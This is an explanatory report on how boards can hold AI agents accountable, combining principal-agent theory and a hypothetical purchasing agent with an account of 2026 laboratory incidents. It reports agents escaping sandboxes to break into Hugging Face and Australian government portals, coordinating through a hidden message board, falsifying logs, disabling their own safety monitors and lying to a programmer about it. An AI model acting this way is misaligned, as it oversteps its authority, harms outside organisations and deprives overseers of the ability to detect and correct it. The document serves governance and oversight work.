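# Accountability for AI systems that act without the board's knowledge

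## What it means for an AI unit to act without the board's knowledge

An organisation's board, or governing body, has final authority over it. The board may be the directors of a company, the trustees of a charity, or the council of a university or a city. Boards do very little of the organisation's work themselves. They appoint senior management, the executives who run the organisation, report to the board and delegate work to departments and teams. Those departments and teams spend money, sign contracts, change computer systems and deal with outsiders in the organisation's name. Organisations have begun to hand some of this work to AI agents, software that takes actions through other programs.

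When an AI system does something the board did not know about and might have forbidden, someone has to be able to find out, stop it and answer for it. Most accountability theory is decades old and describes people. Much of it applies to software, but the parts that don't are ones organisations rely on almost without noticing, such as an employee's wish to keep a job.

### How authority passes down

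Authority in a company starts with the owners, who delegate it to a board, which delegates most of it again. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) gives the standard economic explanation. When thousands of people each hold a few shares, involving all of them in decisions would cost too much, and most lack the skill anyway.

Fama and Jensen split a decision into four steps: proposing it (initiation), choosing whether it goes ahead (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring how it went and rewarding the people involved (monitoring). The same people usually propose a decision and carry it out. Fama and Jensen hypothesise that organisations run by people who do not bear the consequences of their own mistakes survive partly because other people ratify and monitor the decisions. A board ratifies the large decisions and monitors the rest.

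A board cannot approve everything, because of what Fama and Jensen call specific information, "detailed information that is costly to transfer among agents". A buyer in a factory learns which supplier delivers late in winter and which one pads its invoices. Passing all of this to the board would take more effort than it is worth, so the organisation gives the buyer delegated authority, which is power passed down from the board to act for the organisation within stated limits. The board therefore remains unaware of some of what its units know, and if it knew everything they did, it would have much less reason to delegate.

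Economists call the resulting trouble the principal–agent problem. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) describe a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves some decision-making authority. ("Agent" here means anyone who acts for someone else, and the software term comes from this usage.) If both parties look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal, which leads to three kinds of cost. The principal spends money on monitoring, which includes budget limits and operating rules as well as watching. The agent may spend money on guarantees of good behaviour, which Jensen and Meckling call bonding. The third cost is the residual loss, which remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would have served the principal best. Eliminating this loss is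 generally impossible without cost.

Jensen and Meckling focused on owners and top managers, but they point out that the problem exists at every level of management, and in universities and government bureaus too. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of such relationships, in which society relies on governments, governments on AI laboratories, and boards on executives. At each link, the party that acts may know more than the party that depends on it, and may have stronger reasons to proceed than to pause. A board therefore usually receives a summary of other summaries, each written by someone with an interest in how it reads.

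### AI agents and AI units

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions through tools such as email, a database, a payment system or a program that runs code. It acts without a person approving each action, and often takes many in a row. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) contrasts language models as "copilots", which produce text on request, with agents as "autopilots", which pursue a goal through steps that nobody listed in advance. An AI unit is an agent, or a group of agents working together, to which an organisation has delegated a function. The unit's owner is the named person who answers for it.

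Many AI units run in companies that bought the model from a vendor, while others run inside the company that built it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively for the organisation that develops it. They expected the most advanced systems to work there first, out of public view, and in April 2025 they judged that governance of this use "appears absent". The 2026 incidents at OpenAI began in the company's own training runs and evaluations.

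An AI unit differs from a human department in several ways, but comparing agents to staff is a reasonable way to get a board's attention, since no board would let staff work without reporting lines and authority limits. Evans, Gordon and colleagues at the law firm MinterEllison make this comparison in *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (2026). They advise Australian directors to think of agents as a new category of worker, though one that "scales instantly, never sleeps" and can create other workers.

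The obvious reason a board may not know what an AI unit is doing is the unit's speed. A manager who reviews a human buyer's work once a month looks at perhaps a few hundred decisions, and an agent can make that many in a morning. Kolt adds that organisations often delegate work they lack the skill to judge, so even a patient reviewer may not be able to tell good performance from bad.

Copies of one AI agent are likely to share the same faults from the start, whereas human buyers make different mistakes from one another. Some agents can also start further agents. Kolt explains that under the common law of agency, a human agent may appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. Software has no such restriction unless someone builds it in.

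Credentials cause a more mundane and perhaps more common problem. An agent needs an account to log in, and the quickest way to provide one is to lend it an employee's account or a key that several programs already share. If the agent uses an employee's account, the purchasing system records its orders under that employee's name, even though the employee did not place them. Borrowed access also tends to be broader than the agent's task requires. Evans and colleagues give the example of an agent authorised to book travel that may also be technically able to approve expenses or reassign budgets unless someone restricts its access.

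The largest difference is that an AI agent has no career and no liability of its own. Organisations influence people through pay, promotion, dismissal and, in extreme cases, the courts. Kolt examines each of these and finds that they work poorly on software that does not by default value money, liberty or reputation. Programming an agent to care about its own funds would not fix this, because it would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. An organisation can still dismiss an agent, at least in principle, but *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which applies the theory to public bodies, notes that revoking a delegation becomes harder once the software has replaced the people who knew how to do the work.

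The literature is divided on whether AI agents have interests at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says they have none, which removes the classical source of trouble but leaves gaps in instructions and information. Nobody can write down an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve customer tickets quickly may close them unresolved. An agent may also act on sources, such as a vendor's web page, that the principal never sees and would have rejected. Kolt is more guarded, describing limited but growing evidence that agents pursue something like self-interest. The dispute matters less to a board than it seems to, because an agent with no interests of its own can still do a great deal that the board would not want, and it will not feel uneasy and tell a colleague, as an employee might.

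A board learns much of what happens in a human department through gossip, complaints and guilty consciences, and these channels are mostly missing with an AI unit. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), the principal sees an artificial agent only through recorded traces, so governance can decide only on what those traces contain. This is largely right but slightly too strong, because suppliers send invoices and banks send statements whatever the agent records.

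### The purchasing agent

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts and materials, with the head of purchasing as the agent's owner. The agent places 4,000 orders a month and may spend up to £5,000 on each. Only the board may approve commitments above £250,000 a month to one supplier.

The agent could in principle place 4,000 orders of £5,000 each and spend £20 million a month without breaking the order limit. Fifty of these orders to a single supplier would bring the commitment to exactly £250,000, and the fifty-first would take it above the level that requires the board's approval. Fifty-one orders are about 1.3 per cent of the month's total, and an agent working round the clock at an even pace would place them in a little over nine hours.

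Suppose the agent places 60 orders of £4,500 with one supplier in a month, £270,000 in all. Every order passes the £5,000 check, but the total is outside the agent's authority. The ordering software might not stop it, because a system can be able to do things the organisation hasn't allowed it to do. Kolt quotes the fiduciary-law scholar Tamar Frankel making the same point about people, who may use a delegated power for a narrower range of purposes than they are able to.

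Suppose instead that the agent places 48 orders of £5,000, £240,000 in all, with a supplier whose safety certificate has lapsed. It ranked offers by price and took the certificate from the supplier's own web page. The orders break no limit, but the board would have refused them at once. Human agents face this situation too. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of the American rules that Kolt relies on, they must reasonably infer what the principal wants done and must sometimes go back and ask, but an AI agent might do neither.

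The two cases need different fixes. A check that compares spending with limits will catch the £270,000 but not the £240,000. In the lapsed-certificate case, the instructions and the limits themselves are at fault, so enforcing the existing ones more tightly would change nothing.

### Four ways of not knowing

A board does not know about most of the 4,000 orders, and nobody would want it to. Its ignorance becomes a failure when it covers something on which the board would have acted. That can come about in four ways:

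- Nobody had to tell it. Senior management sees £240,000 go to one supplier, and the company's rules send nothing below £250,000 to the board.
- No record existed. The purchasing agent promises a supplier a year's custom by email, and the company's systems store orders but not the agent's emails.
- The record was false. In July 2026, as Rosenbacke and colleagues relate from a UN-mandated panel's brief, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs.
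- The news came too late. OpenAI engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, by the same account, and its wider significance became clear only in a July audit.

After a loss, people tend to lump these problems together in the complaint that the board "wasn't told". This is unhelpful because fixing one problem can leave the others in place. A perfect log doesn't help if nobody was obliged to inform the board. Reporting a false record faster probably makes matters worse, because the board then has a reason for its confidence. The problems can also occur together, as the OpenAI case shows.

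Cases where nobody was required to tell the board deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because a seemingly innocent gap in the rules can allow selective reporting. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), which applies principal-agent theory from economics to groups of AI agents, points out that an agent may report selectively to its principal. The people between the agent and the board may do the same. Where a rule lets senior management choose what to report, the board learns what senior management finds convenient to pass on.

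### Answerability and accountability

Suppose the board does find out about the £270,000 and asks for an explanation. If someone can give one, there is answerability, but accountability requires more. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever is entitled to the explanation, such as a superior, a parliament or a court. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

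Bovens acknowledges a dispute over that last condition, since some scholars would count reporting and debate as enough. Siding with Bovens makes practical sense because, without possible consequences, an explanation is only information that the actor chose to supply. The consequences need only be possible, and they can come from outside the forum. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to apply the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI. They write that a record with a name on it gives answerability, but that "the name is decoration" if the record can change nothing.

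Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies nearly the same test to AI systems themselves and finds that too many of them fail. The test is whether a forum can get information from the system, discuss it with the system, and sanction it. The first two parts are now easier to meet, since a current agent can produce a fluent reason for every one of its 4,000 orders, though that reason may not be the true one. Sanctioning the system is still difficult. Sanctions may also be the harder part when people are held to account, since the interviews behind *No One to Blame* (2026) suggest that enforcing consequences is the critical bottleneck in AI accountability generally.

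So a person has to bear the consequences. At the manufacturer, that person is the head of purchasing, who answers to senior management, which in turn answers to the board. The board has its own legal duties. This arrangement depends on somebody holding the post. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an agent as an instruction that keeps running after the person who gave it has moved on. If the head of purchasing leaves in March and nobody takes over the agent, it will still be placing orders in April and will be able to explain each one.

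## What happened at AI laboratories in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The company was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents searched the internet for the answers to the test. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own software was responsible. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed that their models also attacked outside systems during testing.

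The main source for the OpenAI case is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. It often gives the time of the agents' actions to the minute, because computers logged them, but it is much vaguer about people. OpenAI refers to "an internal team" and "the on-call response staff" without saying whom they told, and it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. Journalists have reported some of the missing details, often from unnamed employees.

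### A message board in May

OpenAI's agents worked in a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct route to the internet. They could reach an internal copy of Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, because some tasks required installing software. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. The notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board, where agents working on separate tasks exchanged requests, and later credentials and techniques.

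The agents built this board using access they already had. OpenAI had given them a shared login for fetching software, and the same login let them write files, so a security team looking for a break-in would not have found one. Similarly, the purchasing agent's access let it place orders beyond its authority.

Some agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI's August report says that on 13 May an agent used a user's exposed access token to search for a file. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found evidence that agents also took over two accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, starting on the same day (*OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, Reuters, in The Straits Times). He and other researchers thought this resembled an attempt to map the network, but they found no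 evidence that it led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about his findings.

By 26 May agents had found a way through Artifactory to the open internet, partly with information from the message board. OpenAI writes that, around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of internet access that the company had not allowed. So OpenAI staff had seen the two main elements of the July intrusion more than six weeks before it happened. OpenAI's first detailed account left a different impression. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Admits Its Own AI Agents Secretly Built a Hidden Message Board*, reporting on a talk that OpenAI researchers gave in early August, stated that the board had grown for about two months without staff noticing.

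Staff had other warnings that month. In September OpenAI published six cases of unintended model behaviour and the date it discovered each. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists at least three that OpenAI dated to 25 May. In one, a model used somebody's exposed access key without permission and made up figures when it still could not find the ones it was looking for. In another, a model uploaded a file to the public internet so that it could cite the file in its answer. It is not publicly known whether the people who found these cases were in touch with the team that saw the message board.

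### The alert in June and the outage in July

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's security staff that something in the research environment was scanning the network for openings. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other systems. The staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

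Their diagnosis was right, which makes the decision harder to understand. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but a plausible guess is that hacking did not alarm them in a test designed to make models hack.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, and the service went down. The next day, responders found an account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised and evidence that the agents had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, launched a rebuilt version and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July the agents had internet access and a new message board.

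According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time of the outage and did not see why communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified the board a week earlier, but the information had not reached these leaders. The leaders appear to have treated the outage as a compromised server. They repaired the server, but the agents continued to pool what they learned.

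In its explanation, OpenAI writes that behaviour of this kind does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take experts from several teams. The company had also focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work more than on research runs. As part of its remedies, OpenAI is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who may decide to pause an experiment, which suggests that these rules were also unclear in June. The lack of clear rules probably did more damage than the gaps in monitoring, because the June alert worked and reached people who understood it.

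### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that anyone there noticed the intrusion while it was happening. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the attack with its own AI system and disclosed it on 16 July, attributing it to autonomous AI agents. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

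Shortly after noon UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's own credentials. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the alert with Hugging Face.

The link between OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face emerged by accident on 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in. The software developer Simon Willison, who assembled a chronology from OpenAI's August talk, writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that this was how OpenAI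 learned it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation.

Hugging Face had by then contained the threat and alerted the FBI, according to Reuters reporting cited in Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work using the family of research models behind most of the intrusion, but it later found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

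### What OpenAI concedes about the early signals

OpenAI writes that in hindsight it can see early signs that "could have triggered an earlier response". Some later press accounts changed "could" to "should", which is a stronger admission than the company made.

In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone took the report to mean that OpenAI had known since late May that its models were reaching the internet. One of its teams did know. Whether that counts as the company knowing depends on how high in the company the information has to reach, and the report leaves out how far it went.

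OpenAI also argues that its improved monitoring would have caught the agents in time. In October it replayed the recorded activity through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert would have come more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. The replay is encouraging, but it was not a hard test because OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, and an alert helps only if people respond to it well.

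On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The run nevertheless continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it, according to *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an account of OpenAI's findings by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had set out a rule that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. On looking further, OpenAI found other cases of agents reaching outside services, some of which the monitoring system had rated less serious than the company expected. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking had been counted as a sign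 that it had not got out.

### Warnings from employees

Months before the July intrusion, two OpenAI employees told top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman first reported this for The New York Times on 29 September, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to the longer text carried by DT Next, an Indian newspaper. The reporters saw the employees' messages, but relied on the employees, who spoke anonymously, for the claim that no extra protections followed.

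The two employees said that other staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed the concerns or acted on them too slowly. Employees also told the reporters that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

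Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He said it had acted immediately on flaws reported by outside researchers, but accepted "a need to move faster" on security. He did not dispute the emails in his published remarks. Some of the outside researchers remember a less welcoming response. When the security company Hacktron demonstrated a way into OpenAI's systems in July, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

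The two employees could not have told executives about the message board, which nobody had yet seen, as far as anyone has reported. Their warning was general, and fast-growing companies presumably receive many such warnings that come to nothing. But they complained about the monitoring of models during testing, the same weakness OpenAI named in August when it explained the incident. The company has treated at least one later warning differently. On 28 September it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns.

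Three days after that announcement, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that it had dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and wrote that dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture" at the company.

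OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, an employee who sees two of the incident's investigators escorted out, and does not know why, may well hesitate to report something awkward.

### Going back through the records

After July OpenAI began searching its old training and testing logs for other incidents, working backwards a month at a time. It already had these logs, but nobody had been reading them for this purpose. They total about 50 petabytes, and the company estimates that a person would need around 66 million years to read that much plain text. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, AI models make a broad search and then three narrower passes, and human investigators examine the remaining cases. The search uses about 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than half a million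 dollars a day.

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without permission or disrupted its services, and prefers to send one when in doubt. A notice does not mean that an agent saw private information or compromised a system. One month into the review, the company had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident, but it expected to find more cases.

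Outsiders found some cases first. Agents linked to OpenAI carried out malicious activity on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised this only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public. Wiedermann-Moeller's discovery about 13 May at least partly fits this pattern. As long as outsiders keep finding cases the company missed, its own count is best read as a minimum.

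The news site Axios reported a much larger number on 26 September. According to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure rests entirely on unnamed sources, who said that some episodes came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. They also said that the total includes failed attempts, and that most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

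The number is less surprising given how many tests these companies run. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape the sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one experiment, where escaping was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The Axios figure is therefore weak evidence of how much damage the models did, but it does suggest how much material somebody would have to sort through to find the few cases that deserve a board's attention.

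### The Australian Medicare portal

In the best-documented case from this review, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access on 18 June to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened public files and some private ones, but Australian authorities said it had not reached any individual's personal data. OpenAI identified the access on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax.

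OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and another 30 to tell the government concerned. It may have spent some of those 30 days checking what the agent had accessed. During the same period, on 26 August, it published its long report on the Hugging Face incident.

The review found unauthorised access to three other Australian public bodies: a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, the Victorian health department and the national health and welfare institute. OpenAI notified the four bodies between 10 and 24 September and published its own account on 28 September. It has since apologised to Australia and promised credits for its AI services.

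Investigators also lost evidence because of the late discovery. Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* describes an analysis by an outside firm, Asymmetric Security, which found that agents had created disposable email accounts while trying to get data from sites including the health and welfare institute's. Those accounts expired after 48 hours, so some of the associated data was no longer available when the analysts looked for it.

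### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI has had the most reported incidents, but other laboratories have had them too. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own runs and disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems in testing (Sabin, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The New York Times reporters add Google to the list, and write that the models at all three companies had acted without the company's knowledge.

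Anthropic said it had misconfigured the test environments. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for some of its own cases, in which models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The explanation is believable, though incomplete. A wrong setting can let an agent reach a real company's server when the testers meant it to attack a simulated one.

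But a wrong setting does not explain why the agent carried on once it was outside, or why weeks or months could pass before anyone noticed. OpenAI's own investigation found that training had also sometimes rewarded models for using tools and routes that nobody had intended them to use, which can make a model more likely to do it again. A misconfigured test is also a poor excuse for the delay, because people often make configuration mistakes and monitoring exists partly to catch them.

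### Agents that switched off their monitors

The most recent cases come from October, after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring. On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system under instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it switched off safety alerts intended for the security team. Three days later an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not done so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

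OpenAI disclosed these events on 20 October, within 17 days of the first and much faster than it had in the spring. It admitted it had no satisfying explanation for them and could not yet tell whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or had some tendency to evade monitoring. In either case, the people in charge could have assumed the agents were safe because they had heard of no problems. The programmer had asked the right question and received a false answer, and some agents in the ExploitGym tests had likewise tried to alter their own message logs.

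### When the boards were told

OpenAI has not said publicly when its board first heard about the incident. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety and security practices. The earliest public sign of its involvement came on 27 July, when *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the committee was overseeing the review. The committee must therefore have known of the incident within a week of 20 July, and it may have known much sooner.

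OpenAI writes that its response teams reported regularly to executive leadership once the company had identified the scope of the activity. It writes less about the board, stating only that the remedial work and the investigation went through the company's established governance processes, which include the committee. It gives no date for a first briefing.

There is also no public evidence that anyone told the directors what a team had seen in May, that staff had let a flagged test continue in June, or that employees had complained to executives about monitoring. The directors may have received briefings that OpenAI has never mentioned. But OpenAI was still developing its rules on which behaviours staff had to escalate when it published its August report, so quite possibly nobody who knew about the message board in May had a duty to tell the directors.

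The critic Gary Marcus argues in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that management should go, and that the board should be liable if it does nothing. His case against the board is about how it responds now. Whether the directors also failed earlier depends on what they knew before July, which is not in the public record.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Board ‘Not Aware Of ChatGPT Launch’*. She also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who then chaired the board, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. He pointed to an independent review that found that concerns about product safety did not drive the board's decision to remove Altman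 in 2023. Toner's account is not evidence about 2026, because she and other directors left after that dispute.

Even less is public about the other three companies. Sabin and the New York Times reporters do not mention the boards of Anthropic, Meta or Google in their accounts of those companies' incidents.

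## Setting the limits of an AI unit's authority

OpenAI's agents built their message board with a login that allowed more than their work required. To prevent this, a board of directors needs to set limits both in a document that states what people may do and in software settings that block any action beyond that. Since 1977, American securities law has described what such limits should achieve, though the concern then was executives with secret bank accounts.

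### The hidden funds of the 1970s

In 1973 the Watergate special prosecutor's work led to charges against several companies for illegal political contributions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then investigated where the money came from. The SEC's *Report on Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices* (1976) describes falsified accounts and secret "slush funds" that companies kept outside their normal accounting and sometimes used to pay foreign officials. According to Time's *A Record of Corporate Corruption*, Gulf Oil laundered $12.3 million for political purposes through a subsidiary in the Bahamas, and 3M set up a Swiss bank account for the same purpose.

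The SEC found that employees and often top managers knew the records were false, while auditors and outside directors often did not. It alleged that senior managers of General Tire and Rubber's international division had approved a fund of up to $3.9 million, run by the head of one affiliate. The company settled without admitting or denying this. About 400 corporations eventually came forward voluntarily, according to *Internal Revenue Service Efforts to Detect Slush Funds in Large Corporations*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. In the cases GAO sampled, companies had recorded the payments as ordinary business expenses.

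The SEC observed that officials who make improper payments are unlikely to record them accurately. It therefore asked Congress to regulate companies' books and the controls around them, and took its list of control objectives from a 1973 auditing standard. Congress adopted those objectives almost word for word in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which President Carter signed on 19 December 1977, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' chronology. They are now in section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act and apply to every company whose securities trade in the United States, whatever its size, according to *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* from the PCAOB, which oversees American auditors.

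### The four control objectives

Under the text the SEC publishes, a company must have internal accounting controls that give "reasonable assurances" of four things. Each has a fairly direct equivalent for the hypothetical manufacturer's purchasing agent.

- Transactions follow management's general or specific authorisation. The agent's general authorisation is its standing permission to place orders of up to £5,000. A specific authorisation is somebody's consent to one particular order. The software should refuse an order that has neither.
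- The company records transactions well enough to prepare its accounts and keep track of its assets. For the agent, this should include promises made by email as well as orders.
- Only people with management's authorisation have access to assets. An agent's login should open only what its task requires, and "assets" has to include data and passwords as well as money.
- The company compares its records with the assets that actually exist, at reasonable intervals, and acts on any difference. For the agent, somebody checks its orders against deliveries, invoices and bank statements.

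The statute concerns accounting, so applying it to everything an agent does is partly an analogy. An agent that breaks into a server or gives a colleague bad advice may never enter into a transaction. The statute also refers to management's authorisation, not the board's. If the SEC was right about General Tire, a division's managers had authorised the slush fund, and the outside directors could still have known nothing about it. A board that relies on these objectives therefore has to limit what its managers may authorise. The SEC saw this gap and pressed companies to set up audit committees of independent directors as well.

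### Turning the board's sentence into a rule

Boards commonly keep a schedule of reserved matters, which lists the decisions that only the board may take, such as selling a division or borrowing above a set amount. A delegation of authority sets out who may decide the rest, and up to what limit. Both documents are written for human readers, who fill gaps with common sense or by asking someone.

Any director would understand the manufacturer's limit of £250,000 a month to one supplier, but to build it a programmer needs to know whether three subsidiaries of the same group count as one supplier, whether a commitment begins with the order or the invoice, and whether a month is a calendar month or any period of 30 days. With a calendar month, the agent could place 51 orders of £4,900 on 31 March and another 51 on 1 April, committing £499,800 in two days without breaking the rule. The board may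 never have thought about these questions, and if nobody asks it, the programmer will decide the answers.

Once someone with the authority has settled the definitions, the rule is short. Let *v* be the value of a new order and *C* the total that the company has already committed to that supplier this month. The ordering software accepts the order only if

*v* ≤ £5,000 and *C* + *v* ≤ £250,000.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) explain in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that rules in this form are practical because ordinary software can enforce them without any AI. They distinguish limits on resources, such as the folders, accounts and tools an agent may use, from limits on tasks. Resources are easy to list, but nobody can write out in advance every step that a task like finding a better supplier might involve. South and colleagues recommend starting with resources, so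 that even a tricked agent can damage only what it can reach.

This advice is sound but would not help much here, because the purchasing agent needs the ordering system to do its job and could overspend using that system alone. The manufacturer also has to limit how the agent uses the system.

### What each kind of limit stops

A cumulative cap stops the split orders that a limit on single orders lets through. Suppose the agent tries to place 60 orders of £4,900 with one supplier in a month, £294,000 in all. The first 51 total £249,900. The 52nd would take the total over the cap, to £254,800, so the software blocks that order and every later one of that size.

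If the factory needs £294,000 of steel and the software rejects any order above £5,000, an agent may split the purchase just to get the job done, without trying to evade anything. A limit on single orders can therefore produce the split purchases that bypass the board, which is a good reason not to use one alone.

| Kind of limit | Setting for the purchasing agent | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
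|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | £5,000 an order | One very large mistake | The 60 split orders | Large legitimate purchases need another route |
| Cumulative | £250,000 a month per supplier | The 52nd order | Overspending spread across many suppliers | Every order has to update a shared total |
| Rate | Ten orders an hour | A sudden burst of orders | Slow accumulation over a month | Delays at busy times |
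| Approved counterparties | A list of checked suppliers | Orders to unknown or fraudulent sellers | Too many orders to a supplier on the list | Staff must maintain the list, and the agent passes over cheaper newcomers |
| Prior human approval | A person's consent before the order goes out | Whatever the person recognises as wrong | Whatever the person waves through | Staff time and waiting |

A cumulative cap is harder to build than it looks. After 50 orders the total is £245,000, which leaves room for one more order. If the agent sends two at the same instant, the software may check both against the old total and accept both. The software has to check and update the total in a single step, and every agent that can buy from the supplier has to use the same total.

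Rate limits mainly give people time to intervene, so how much they help depends on how fast people react. At ten orders an hour, the agent can still place 7,200 orders in a 30-day month, more than it needs, but it cannot commit more than £50,000 in any one hour. An agent at this rate could place 25 orders, worth up to £125,000, in the two and a half hours that OpenAI took to stop its flagged training run in September.

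A list of approved suppliers would have caught the £240,000 of orders to the supplier whose safety certificate had lapsed, if each entry on the list expired with the certificate. Someone would also have to get the certificate from the issuing body rather than from the supplier.

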